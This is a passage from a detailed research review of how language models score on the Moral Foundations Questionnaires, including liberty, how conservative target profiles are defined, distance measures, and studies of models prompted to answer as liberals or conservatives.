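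On average, the models rated violations of liberty, care and fairness as more serious than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less serious, with the largest gap on loyalty. Kirgis charts the gaps by company and gives no overall figure for liberty, so the size of that difference is less clear than its direction. The biggest differences among the models themselves were mostly about loyalty, and the next biggest separated models stricter about purity from models stricter about fairness and liberty.

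For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average, toward care, fairness and liberty. The companies have since replaced the newest models he tested, which date from the first half of 2025, so the trend may or may not have continued.

Kirgis interprets the overall pattern as a liberal slant. For liberty, whether that interpretation holds depends on which kind of liberty the vignettes measure. A man who bullies his fiancée over politics restricts her personal choices, and liberals scored higher than conservatives on lifestyle liberty. A model could condemn him severely and still favor high taxes and strict regulation of business. The human baseline also averages all respondents, so it does not show whether the models' liberty ratings are closer to those of liberals or libertarians.

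In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between foundations. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 1,079 everyday dilemmas, each with one possible action for each of six foundations, including liberty. In one test, a model saw all six actions and picked one. In another, it saw a single action and decided whether to take it.

| Model | Chose the liberty action from six | Accepted the liberty action alone |
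|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 77% |
| Claude 2 | 18% | 53% |
| Claude 3 | 19% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 | 15% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13% | 67% |

A model choosing at random from six actions would pick liberty 17% of the time, and most of these models chose it slightly less often than that. Most choices went to care and fairness. Liberty usually came third, well ahead of loyalty, which was chosen 3% to 6% of the time.

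The two columns rank the models differently. Claude 3 chose liberty most often from the six actions but accepted it least often alone, while Llama 3 70B chose it least often and was among the readiest to accept it. Much of the difference comes from how readily each model agrees in general, since the Claude models accepted fewer actions of every kind and the GPT models accepted more. For eight of the nine models, the acceptance rate for liberty was within five percentage points of the model's average for all six foundations. Acceptance rates are therefore a poor measure of how much a model values liberty compared with the other foundations.

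A third test, in which the models chose between two actions at a time, is more informative. The figures below show how often four of the models preferred the liberty action to each alternative.

| Liberty against | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 36% | 32% | 39% | 30% |
| Fairness | 37% | 45% | 44% | 40% |
| Authority | 49% | 59% | 58% | 49% |
| Purity | 57% | 59% | 61% | 59% |
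| Loyalty | 68% | 76% | 76% | 73% |

All four models chose care and fairness over liberty more often than not, and liberty over purity and loyalty. GPT-4o and Claude 3 also chose liberty over authority in nearly 60% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 chose the two about equally often. Jotautaitė and colleagues did not give the dilemmas to people, so it is unclear whether the models value liberty more or less than people do.

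The actions also vary in how well they represent liberty. In one dilemma, a manager discovers a security flaw in the company's software, and the liberty action is to give users tools to protect themselves. That is self-reliance, but nobody in the story is dominating anyone. The researchers count liberty as represented in 806 of the dilemmas and care in 1,068, which could explain some of the preference for care.

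### What a profile without liberty misses

The American averages show how much a five-score profile distorts the position of libertarians. When the averages are multiplied by six to fit the usual scale of 0 to 30, the straight-line distance on the original five foundations is 7.0 points between the average libertarian and the average liberal, and 13.3 points between the average libertarian and the average conservative. Adding the two liberty scales as further axes changes these distances to 14.1 and 14.7, so the average libertarian, who looks like a lukewarm liberal on the five foundations alone, is about equally far from both sides. These figures are approximate because far fewer people answered the liberty items.

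Omitting liberty matters when the target is a libertarian. A model could match all five of the libertarian's scores and still endorse government control of people's money and private lives, because none of the scores measures support for liberty. A model that gave low ratings to every moral concern would also come close, so the scores can't distinguish someone with few moral convictions from someone whose overriding conviction is liberty.

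Iyer and colleagues quote a good example from Ron Paul, then a Republican congressman with strongly libertarian views, who opposed a law against online gambling. He did not dispute that gambling might be immoral, but he objected to the government punishing people for it. The purity scale might pick up disapproval of gambling, but neither questionnaire has a scale for the objection that decided his vote.

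Many conservatives share part of this outlook. In the 2012 averages, their two highest scores were on economic and lifestyle liberty. Some items are easier to agree with than others, so the gap between conservatives and liberals is better evidence than this ranking. Based on the published effect sizes, that gap is about two standard deviations on economic liberty, compared with about 1.6 on purity, which has the widest gap of the original five foundations. Part of the gap on economic liberty may reflect views on economic policy, but a profile of conservatives that leaves out economic liberty still omits one of the clearest differences between their answers and liberals'.

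The MFQ-2's proportionality scale captures some of the concern for liberty, since people who think hard work should pay often also want the government to leave earnings alone. But reward for merit and freedom from interference are different principles. A libertarian may think the government has no right to take an inherited fortune, even though the heir did nothing to earn it.

A researcher could add the 2012 liberty items to either questionnaire, keeping economic and lifestyle liberty as separate axes. The lifestyle scale would need more work first, because its three items have an alpha of only 0.60. The existing averages come from American volunteers who visited one website between 2007 and 2011, so any liberty target would need new data from people.

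## What a conservative target means in each version

To steer a language model toward a conservative moral profile, a researcher has to define "conservative" as a set of scores. For the MFQ-1, psychologists have published the average scores of people who call themselves conservative. For the MFQ-2, the main left–right result is a set of slopes relating scores to political position, and slopes alone don't specify target scores.

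### The target on the original questionnaire

On the MFQ-1, a conservative target scores lower than a liberal one on care and fairness and higher on loyalty, authority and purity. The size of the differences depends on the sample. The table below shows the averages that Iyer and colleagues published for visitors to YourMorals.org, converted to the usual scale of 0 to 30. It also repeats the earlier estimate for someone one standard deviation more conservative than average, which is based on correlations from outside the United States.

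| Profile | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YourMorals liberals | 22.1 | 22.6 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| YourMorals conservatives | 18.2 | 18.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| Estimated right-leaning person | 19.4 | 19.3 | 17.4 | 18.4 | 14.4 |

The YourMorals conservatives have a much flatter profile than the estimated right-leaning person. Either profile could serve as the conservative target, but they are 4.5 points apart in straight-line distance, nearly a third of the 14.7 points between the YourMorals liberals and conservatives. YourMorals volunteers are unusually interested in politics, so their conservative average is a reasonable target for a committed American conservative but a poor one for an ordinary right-leaning voter.

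### What the revised questionnaire adds

Atari and colleagues asked the 3,902 people in their 19-country study to place themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right. They predicted each person's position from all six MFQ-2 scores at once. Each coefficient is how many steps further right a person is predicted to be for one extra point on a foundation, with the other five scores held constant.

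| Foundation | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| Equality | −0.57 | 0.05 |
| Proportionality | +0.30 | 0.08 |
| Loyalty | +0.24 | 0.08 |
| Authority | +0.55 | 0.09 |
| Purity | +0.13 | 0.06 |

The MFQ-2 splits the old fairness scale into equality and proportionality, which relate to conservatism in opposite directions, so a conservative target is lower on equality and higher on proportionality. Translating "lower fairness" literally would lower both, which is wrong for proportionality. The evidence for higher proportionality is weaker among Americans, since Skurka and colleagues found that it distinguished conservatives from liberals in only one of their two samples.

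The slopes are shallow. Someone who scores a full point lower than another person on care and equality, and a full point higher on the other four scales, would be only about two steps further right (the absolute values of the six coefficients sum to 2.04). A full point is a large difference on these five-point scales, where most standard deviations are between 0.6 and 1.

These coefficients also do not show how much higher or lower conservatives score on each foundation. A partial coefficient, one that holds the other scores constant, can be close to zero on a scale where the groups clearly differ. *Moral trade-offs* provides a good example with MFQ-1 scores. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* reports correlations with conservatism of 0.50 for authority and 0.36 for loyalty, and a correlation of 0.69 between the two scales.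 With authority held constant, the standardized coefficient for loyalty is

(0.36 − 0.50 × 0.69) / (1 − 0.69²) ≈ 0.03

Steering a model along the coefficients would leave loyalty almost unchanged, so the model would not match the average conservative, who scores noticeably higher on it. The MFQ-2 coefficient for purity, 0.13, may also be small because purity scores tend to rise with authority and loyalty scores.

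A direction also doesn't specify how far to move. The most extreme profile in this direction scores 1 on care and equality and 5 on every other foundation, which is a caricature of a conservative as someone who doesn't care at all about people who are suffering.

The 19 countries do not include the United States. The statistical model gives each country its own baseline but uses the same slopes for all of them, so the slope of −0.57 for equality is an average over places as different as Ireland and Saudi Arabia. A researcher who estimates an American conservative's scores by adding these slopes to an American average is assuming that the slopes apply in the United States too.

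The published supplement doesn't supply the missing location either. Atari and colleagues give Americans' average answers to individual items, but for all respondents together, and a chart of how foundation scores correlate with conservatism among 515 Americans. From the item averages of the 491 Americans in Study 1b, it is possible to work out roughly where the average respondent stood in September 2020:

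| Care | Equality | Proportionality | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Loyalty is missing because three of its items were reworded after the first pool. They originally asked about family and country, and the final versions ask about a sports team and the community. These five scores describe an online sample without regard to politics, so they are a starting point for an American target but not for a conservative one.

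The raw data are public, however. In Study 3, nearly 1,160 Americans answered the final MFQ-2 and reported their politics. Averaging the scores of those on the right would show where they fall on each foundation, though only for a convenience sample.

The choice of country matters at least as much as the choice of ideology. Average equality scores range from 2.61 in New Zealand to 3.56 in Egypt, excluding Japan, which had the lowest average at 2.27. This 0.95-point gap appears larger than the difference between left and right within countries, based on the next calculation.

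### The curves at the extremes

A straight line from left to right poorly describes equality and proportionality scores. Atari and colleagues added a squared term for political position and found a U-shaped relation for equality, with higher scores at both extremes, and an inverted U for proportionality, with lower scores at the extremes. They found no curve for care, loyalty or authority and only a slight one for purity.

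If s is the number of steps to the right of the middle of the scale, the published coefficients give these changes from the score of someone in the middle:

equality: −0.06s + 0.02s²

proportionality: +0.05s − 0.006s²

Counting from the middle is an assumption, but it fits the finding that people on the right score lower on equality, whereas counting from the left end would make equality scores rise steeply toward the right.

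| Position on the ten-point scale | Equality | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (far left) | +0.68 | −0.35 |
| 3 | +0.28 | −0.16 |
| 5.5 (middle) | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| 10 (far right) | +0.14 | +0.10 |

Equality scores vary mostly on the left, and center-right respondents score almost the same as centrists. On the far right, equality rises again to slightly above the center, whereas a straight line with a slope of −0.06 would put it 0.27 points below. Proportionality rises quickly from the far left and then levels off, so the far right scores lower than a straight line would predict but not lower than the center. The far-right figures are especially rough because the coefficients are rounded.

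The average for "conservatives" therefore depends on which respondents a researcher counts as conservative. People at 10 score higher on equality than people at 7, although the slope implies they would score lower. Religion may explain part of this, because more religious respondents scored higher on equality once their other scores were held constant. A habit of giving high answers is less likely to explain it, since that should bend the proportionality curve upward too.

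### Three profiles with the same average

A researcher could keep a single fairness score by averaging equality and proportionality. The three invented people below have the same average and the same scores on the other four foundations. The last column shows where the coefficients would place each person politically, relative to the one whose equality and proportionality scores are equal.

| Profile | Equality | Proportionality | Average | Predicted position |
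|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit first | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.7 steps to the right |
| Balanced | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | – |
| Equal shares first | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.7 steps to the left |

Only the person who puts merit first fits the conservative pattern. A model that matched the average of 3.2 could have any of these three profiles, so a test that used only the average would pass all of them.

These people would get similar scores on the old fairness scale, though that score is not exactly this average. Based on the old score's correlations with the two new scales in Study 3, and on New Zealand's standard deviations (about 1.0 for equality and 0.7 for proportionality), moving from "merit first" to "equal shares first" raises the expected old score by about 0.5 standard deviations through equality and lowers it by nearly as much through proportionality, a net change of less than 0.1.

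That is only an expected score, since the two new scales explain little of the variation in the old fairness scale. The old loyalty scale also predicts equality. When Atari and colleagues predicted equality from all five old scores, the coefficient was 0.28 for loyalty and 0.29 for fairness.

### How far a model is from the target

Once a target has a location, a researcher can use the squared Mahalanobis distance, d², to measure how far a model's profile is from it. The arithmetic is easy for two scales when each gap is exactly one standard deviation. If r is the correlation between the scales, then

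both gaps in the same direction: d² = 2 / (1 + r)

gaps in opposite directions: d² = 2 / (1 − r)

For loyalty and authority in the Norwegian sample that Andersen and Dichas used, these formulas give the earlier distances of about 1.2 and 6.1. A patriot who despises officials might have the larger distance, 6.1.

The result changes when the other three foundations, which these figures leave out, are included using the full table of Norwegian correlations. In the next table, each gap is one standard deviation, and any foundation not mentioned is exactly on target.

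| How the model misses the target | d² on all five scales | Squared straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority too high | 2.4 | 2 |
| Loyalty too high, authority too low | 6.7 | 2 |
| All five scores too high | 2.0 | 5 |
| Care and fairness too low, the other three too high | 4.0 | 5 |

The first distance doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 because purity normally rises with loyalty and authority, and here it did not. The last two rows are the most useful for judging a steered model. By this measure, a model that gives high answers to everything is closer to the target than one that exaggerates the conservative pattern by the same amount on each scale, because people who score high on one foundation tend to score high on the others.

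The distance also depends on the population. A model that is one standard deviation too low on equality and one too high on proportionality has a d² of 1.9 with the Belgian correlation between the two scales and 3.8 with the much higher Emirati one. A model's distance on the MFQ-1 can't be compared directly with its distance on the MFQ-2, because members of a group have an average d² of 5 from the group's own mean on the MFQ-1 and 6 on the MFQ-2.

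A small distance from the conservative average may not distinguish a right-leaning profile from a left-leaning one. With the Norwegian covariances and the correlations from outside the United States, the d² between the average person one standard deviation to the left and the average person one standard deviation to the right is about 1.1. A model that reproduced the left-leaning profile exactly would be much closer to the right-leaning average than a typical member of the population is. With the wider gaps in the YourMorals averages, the d² between the liberal and conservative profiles is about 7.5. In either case, it helps to report the distance to the liberal average as well, because a model that has become conservative should be nearer the conservative one.

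Noise in the scales also affects the distance. Atari and colleagues measured the unsquared Mahalanobis distance between the average man and woman in each country. Correcting for small samples and unreliable scales raised it from 0.56 to 2.13 in Mexico and lowered it from 0.46 to 0.36 in France. Changes this large suggest treating a distance estimated from a couple of hundred respondents with caution.

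### Which conservatives each version can tell apart

A religious conservative, a free-market conservative, a libertarian and a nationalist may all vote for the same party. The two versions of the questionnaire differ in how well they distinguish these groups.

| Kind of conservative | MFQ-1 | MFQ-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | High purity, partly through an item about God | High purity, with no item about God |
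| Free-market | No scale for reward by merit | Low equality and high proportionality |
| Libertarian | Looks like a lukewarm liberal | Probably low equality, but still no liberty scale |
| Nationalist | High loyalty | High loyalty, mixed with loyalty to other groups |

Religious conservatives are the easiest to recognize on either version. In Study 3 of the MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues predicted religiosity from all six scores at once. Purity was by far the best predictor, with a standardized coefficient of 0.64, compared with 0.22 for authority and −0.22 for proportionality. People who score higher on proportionality tend to be further right but, when their other scores are equal, less religious, so a religious profile and a general right-wing profile can differ on that foundation.

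Across the 19 countries, Christians averaged 3.92 on proportionality and people with no religion 3.74. Christians scored higher on all six scales, and the coefficient for proportionality is negative only once their other scores are taken into account. A researcher who set a religious target from the coefficient alone would lower proportionality, even though Christians' actual average is higher.

The gain from the MFQ-2 is clearest for free-market conservatives. A preference for distributing rewards by merit had a coefficient of 0.59 for proportionality and −0.29 for equality. Support for redistributing income had 0.56 for equality and zero for proportionality. Opposition to redistribution therefore shows up as a low equality score, and belief in merit mainly as a high proportionality score. A free-market conservative should have both, while someone who wants hard work to be rewarded but also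 wants smaller income gaps should have only the high proportionality score.

Libertarians remain a problem because neither version measures liberty, and a single-number target makes them even harder to identify. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, plan to test whether liberals prioritize the individualizing foundations over the binding ones, which amounts to subtracting the binding average from the individualizing average. On the MFQ-1 averages that Iyer and colleagues published, the difference is 1.84 points per item for liberals, −0.12 for conservatives and 0.99 for libertarians. The difference for the average moderate American on the questionnaire's own scoring form is 0.89, so a libertarian would look like a moderate on this measure.

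A nationalist should score high on loyalty, and in Study 3 loyalty was the best predictor of group loyalty on a separate scale, with a coefficient of 0.65. But only three of the six MFQ-2 loyalty items concern the country. Musa and colleagues plan to test a version that splits loyalty between group and country, as Zakharin and Bates did. Until such a split is established, a researcher who wants a nationalist target could report the three country items separately, though that score would be less reliable.

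### What a target has to state

Two papers can both report steering a model toward "conservative values" while using very different targets. Readers can check such a claim only if the paper specifies four things about its target.

1. The version of the questionnaire, including its answer scale. The original MFQ-2 has five answer options, but Musa and colleagues describe a seven-point scale in their German protocol, so a German average would need converting before anyone compared it with the others.
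2. The population, including the country, the date and what counted as conservative. Choosing the label "conservative" is different from choosing 7 or higher on a left–right scale, and the curve for equality means that the cutoff matters.
3. Whether the target is a mean or a direction. A mean tells the researcher when to stop, while a direction can only show whether the model moved the right way. If the direction comes from a regression, the researcher should also say that the coefficients are partial.
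4. Which scales count. A score for "binding morality" can rise if it includes proportionality, as it does for Musa and colleagues, and stay the same if it does not.

A complete target might be the average scores on all six MFQ-2 scales for the Americans in Study 3 who placed themselves at 7 or higher on the ten-point political scale in September 2021. It would describe only an online sample from one month, but another researcher could calculate the same six numbers and check how close a model came to them.

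## How models prompted as liberals or conservatives score

Most tests of political persona prompts have used the MFQ-1. In these tests, a model told to answer as a liberal usually matches real liberals more closely than a model told to answer as a conservative matches real conservatives. The conservative answers mostly exaggerate loyalty and authority. The cause is harder to identify because the studies differ in answer scale, human baseline and model age.

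### The first tests

Abdulhai and colleagues focused on DaVinci2, a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The table gives the distances they found between the model's scores and a human group's averages, with and without a one-line political prompt. Each distance is the sum of the gaps on the five foundations. Scores run from 0 to 5, so a distance of 1 means an average gap of 0.2 points per foundation.

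| Human sample | Liberals, no prompt | Liberals, liberal prompt | Conservatives, no prompt | Conservatives, conservative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous online | 4.03 | 2.53 | 1.23 | 2.44 |
| American | 4.83 | 2.60 | 2.57 | 2.90 |
| Korean | 3.53 | 1.63 | 2.57 | 2.97 |

The liberal prompt brought the model much closer to liberals in all three samples, while the conservative prompt moved it away from conservatives in all three. But the model ended up about equally far from the two groups it was imitating (2.53 and 2.44 in the anonymous sample). The prompts had opposite effects because DaVinci2 was already close to conservatives without a prompt. It gave the five foundations fairly similar weight, much as conservatives do, and the conservative prompt overshot.

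The overshoot was largest on fairness, which the conservative prompt pushed well below what real conservatives report. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had absorbed a caricature of conservatism from its training data. The caricature also affected how the model responded to a simulated request to donate to Save the Children. It gave $93 on average with no prompt, $96 as a liberal and $24 as a conservative, when it usually refused. A meta-analysis the paper cites found that American conservatives give more to charity than liberals. The donation figures come from only 20 runs per prompt and vary widely, but the gap is large.

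*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2023) tested written arguments instead of questionnaire answers. It gave short scenarios to models from 2020 to 2022 in the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Meta OPT families, and prompted them to judge whether an action was justifiable and argue for that verdict as a liberal or a conservative. According to the project's website, the models drew more on the binding foundations as conservatives and more on the individualizing foundations as liberals. This is the right direction, but it does not show whether the amounts match those of real conservatives.

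### Twelve open models

Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with 12 open-weight models released in 2023 and 2024, including Meta's Llama 2 and 3, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Each model filled in the questionnaire 50 times in each of four conditions (no persona, liberal, moderate and conservative), or 2,400 questionnaires in all. The persona was one line telling the model that it was politically and ethically liberal, moderate or conservative. The model saw one item at a time.

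Münker compared the results with three human samples: the 1,613 people in the first 2009 study, 7,226 Americans and 478 South Koreans. Models with a liberal persona were an average distance of 0.665 from human liberals, and models with a conservative persona were an average distance of 0.972 from human conservatives.

Münker describes these figures as mean squared errors in the text but as absolute differences in the table caption. The numbers fit the caption. For eight of the 12 models with a conservative persona, the distance to American liberals is exactly 0.720 larger than the distance to American conservatives. Absolute differences can produce the same gap for several models that err in the same directions, but squared errors almost never would. The two averages therefore mean that the personas missed by about two thirds of a point and one point per foundation (4.0 and 5.8 points on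 the usual scale of 0 to 30). Even the smaller miss is larger than the 0.57-point gap between real liberals and real conservatives in the 2012 study of stereotypes.

The averages hide a split between models. The distances below are averages over the three human samples, worked out from Münker's table.

| Model | First released | Liberal persona to liberals | Conservative persona to conservatives |
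|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 2024 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 0.69 | 1.53 |

Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B imitated conservatives better than liberals, while the other nine models imitated liberals better. In the Llama and Gemma families, the newer version was much worse at imitating conservatives than the older one. Münker found no consistent link with model size. Every conservative persona scored closer to American conservatives than to American liberals, but the models did not accurately reproduce conservatives' scores.

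The example prompt that Münker prints lists six possible answers, from 0 to 5, but then tells the model to respond with a number from 1 to 5. A model that followed this instruction could never strongly disagree with a statement. This would raise scores most where the right answers are low, as liberals' are on loyalty, authority and purity. The error therefore probably hurt the liberal persona more than the conservative one, and it can't explain why the conservative persona did worse.

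The 1,613 people in the 2009 sample answered only an early set of relevance items, while the models answered both halves of the later questionnaire. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same human sample, so part of the distance between human and model scores in both studies comes from comparing answers to different questions.

Münker also measured how much a model's answers to the same question varied between runs. For the seven models with published figures, the average variance was 0.15 without a persona, 0.18 for liberals, 0.24 for conservatives and 0.37 for moderates. The figure for moderates is high almost entirely because of one model, Qwen 72B, although Münker suggests that the word "moderate" is ambiguous. Without Qwen 72B, the average is 0.25 for moderates, 0.26 for conservatives, and 0.16 both for liberals and without a persona.

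### Political labels and detailed biographies

Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, varied how much political and personal detail they put in the prompt. They tested three models from 2024 (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek's chat model) and one from 2023, Wizard-Vicuna 30B, an open model with few safeguards. In the neutral condition, the models simply answered statements from the 2009 research. In the explicit condition, the prompt asked for the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology. In the persona condition, the models answered as one of 28 invented people, 14 for each side, whose age, religion, job and home followed statistics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. One conservative was a 61-year-old Protestant who owned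 a hardware store in small-town Iowa.

Answers under the explicit liberal prompt were within 0.3 points of those of human liberals on all five foundations, and the differences on fairness and purity were too small to distinguish from chance. Answers under the explicit conservative prompt did not match those of human conservatives on any foundation. The largest standardized differences (d, the gap divided by the typical spread of the answers) were 0.835 on loyalty and 0.824 on care. The biographies produced larger differences, with a d of 2.644 on authority and 2.300 on purity for the conservatives.

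Those last two figures look so large partly because the conservative personas' answers varied little. On the six-point scale, the biographies overshot by 1.38 points on both authority and purity, and by 1.13 points on loyalty, where d was only 0.893.

The explicit conservative answers were 0.4 to 0.8 points higher than those of human conservatives on all five foundations. The published table gives the difference on purity as −0.49, but the minus sign appears to be a misprint. Elsewhere in the table, the neutral answers are 0.65 above human conservatives on purity and 0.16 above the explicit conservative answers, which puts the explicit answers 0.49 above the humans.

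The answer scale the models used is also unclear. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe answers from 1 to 6, as in the 2009 study, but the final prompt they print lists answers from 0 to 5, and they mention no conversion. If the models answered from 0 to 5 and the answers weren't converted, every model score would be a point too low, and the explicit conservative prompt would have overshot by 1.4 to 1.8 points. Added to the YourMorals average for conservatives, that overshoot would put care at about 5.8 out of 6, which is implausible for an average over four models. More likely, they converted the answers without saying so, or the models used the 1-to-6 scale.

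Whichever it was, the offset cancels when you subtract one model score from another. The next table therefore shows how much higher conservatives scored than liberals, for the humans and for the models in both conditions, calculated from the published differences.

| Foundation | Humans | Explicit prompts | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.55 | +0.03 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | −0.67 | −0.14 | −0.32 |
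| Loyalty | +0.29 | +0.89 | +1.58 |
| Authority | +0.82 | +1.55 | +2.74 |
| Purity | +1.04 | +1.50 | +2.57 |

The explicit prompts tripled the gap on loyalty and nearly doubled it on authority, while the gap on care disappeared. With biographies, the gaps on authority and purity were wider than even the exaggerated gaps people guessed in the 2012 study, which were at most 1.66 for authority and 1.93 for purity. So the models portrayed conservatives as much more devoted to authority than they are, but no less caring than liberals.

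Part of the overshoot from the biographies may be accurate, because the human baseline comes from volunteers on a website, and a rural Protestant shopkeeper probably does care more about purity than the average conservative volunteer. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also built some of the biographies by combining seven to nine of the most typical traits of one side, which makes a person more extreme than most members of that side. Their liberals include a startup founder in Singapore and an artist in Vancouver, who are odd choices to represent American liberals. A fair test would need answers from real people who match the biographies.

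The neutral answers resembled the explicit conservative ones, differing significantly from them only on fairness. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues interpret this as a similarity between the models' default reasoning and the models' conception of conservatism. They also found that the neutral answers matched neither human group.

### Predictions about Republicans and Democrats

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how Republicans and Democrats answer, without asking them to play a member of either party. The human data came from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats among the 919 Americans in Talaifar and Swann's study of identity fusion. The six models, from 2023 and 2024, included GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Qwen2.5 72B, and each answered 20 times.

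The study tests an idea from psychology, that people judge a group by the traits that set it apart instead of the traits that are common in it. Red hair is an example. Only about 10% of people of Irish descent have it, but it is much rarer elsewhere, so people overestimate how many Irish people are redheads. A stereotype of this kind contains some truth and exaggerates it. Jeoung and colleagues express the exaggeration as a number γ:

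predicted Republican average = (1 + γ) × actual Republican average − γ × actual Democratic average

If γ is 0, the prediction is accurate. If it is 1, the predicted Republican average lies beyond the real one by the full distance between the parties. Over the whole questionnaire, γ was 0.02 for Llama 2 70B, 0.27 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Gemini, 0.60 for GPT-4 and 0.90 for Qwen2.5. Only Llama 3 8B had a negative γ, −0.33, because it placed Republicans below their real scores on loyalty, authority and purity. Most of the models exaggerated more on policy questions, such as health insurance and defense spending, where γ ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. People who answered the same policy questions about the parties had a γ of 0.44.

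The models exaggerated partisan differences mainly on loyalty and authority. Judging by the published figures, real Republicans scored about 0.6 points higher than Democrats on authority, on a scale from 1 to 6. GPT-4 put them 1.6 points apart and Gemini nearly 2. The models did not exaggerate the difference on care, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 predicted that Republicans would be more caring than they reported being. Similarly, the care gap vanished under the explicit prompts. Liberals in the 2012 study instead predicted that conservatives would be less caring than they reported being.

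Jeoung and colleagues tried to reduce the stereotyping by prompting. In one method, they explained the bias to the model, showed it its first answer and asked for a revision. On the moral questionnaire, this lowered their index of stereotyping for GPT-4 from 157 to 18, compared with 23 for the human answers. It was also the best method there for four of the six models. The index compares how distinctive an answer is in a model's predictions with how common it really is, so it can fall without the predicted averages moving closer to the real ones.

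### How far and how steadily personas move the scores

Political prompts could fail because models barely respond to personas or because their answers are erratic. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 for both problems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. They used 100 short descriptions of people that weren't specifically political. Each model answered all 30 questionnaire items ten times in the role of each person.

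Susceptibility measures how much a model's answers change with the persona. For each item, Costa and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the personas' average answers, then averaged these standard deviations over the 30 items. If three personas averaged 2, 3 and 4 on an item, its standard deviation would be about 0.8. Robustness measures how consistent the answers are when a persona answers the same item repeatedly. It is 1 divided by the typical standard deviation of the repeated answers.

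| Model | Susceptibility | Robustness | Typical spread of repeated answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 107.7 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 14.5 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 12.9 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4 | 0.77 | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.31 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most susceptible of the 15 models, was only 1.6 times as susceptible as GPT-4o mini, the least. Robustness differed by a factor of 33 and depended almost entirely on which company made the model. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from the later stages of training, when a company shapes how its model behaves, and susceptibility mainly from the earlier stage, when the model learns from text. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since companies also differ in their training text. The robustness figures apply only at a low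 temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and they rise without limit as the temperature approaches zero.

Even for DeepSeek V3, the personas made more than twice as much difference as the random variation, so the models do respond to personas, and averaging ten answers removes most of the noise. One persona produced average scores across all the models of 4.6 on authority and 4.4 on purity, far above the 3.3 and 3.0 of YourMorals conservatives. A robust model is not necessarily accurate, because it can repeat the same caricature every time.

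Costa and colleagues also published each model's scores without a persona, which helps to explain the odd result about neutral answers. The 15 models averaged 4.1 for care, 4.4 for fairness, 2.5 for loyalty, 2.6 for authority and 2.0 for purity. Adding up the gaps across the five foundations, as Abdulhai and colleagues did, puts this average profile 2.5 points from YourMorals liberals and 4.9 from YourMorals conservatives. Eleven of the 15 models were closer to the liberals. The exceptions were GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues probably tested the last two, or close versions of them, which would be half of their small selection.

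Most models also start on the liberal side in other kinds of test. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on political traits in role-played conversations. They averaged 16.4 out of 20 on liberal traits and 9.3 on conservative ones, with deference to authority lowest at 6.1. Such a model starts much further from a conservative target than DaVinci2 did, so the same miss now reflects the prompt more than the starting point.

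### Why conservative prompts miss

Stereotyping best explains the scores on the binding foundations. The models exaggerated loyalty and authority both when they played a conservative and when they predicted Republicans' answers, and more biographical detail made the exaggeration worse. The later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot may be part of the cause. Jeoung and colleagues compared the chat and raw versions of Llama 2 70B on the policy questions. The two gave the same answer in 40% of cases, and the raw version exaggerated the Republican position less in another 25%. This was a preliminary check on one model from 2023.

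The explicit conservative prompt produced scores that were too high on care and fairness, which stereotyping does not explain. The better explanation is a habit of agreeing with every item, which raises the scores on all five foundations. In Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' data, the neutral answers scored 0.5 to 1.0 points above human conservatives on each foundation, so their profile looks like the conservative one raised by about 0.7 points. A model that agrees with everything has a flat profile, so the neutral answers could look conservative without any political leaning. A one-point error in converting the scale could also raise all the scores, though the mismatch visible in the printed prompt would lower them.

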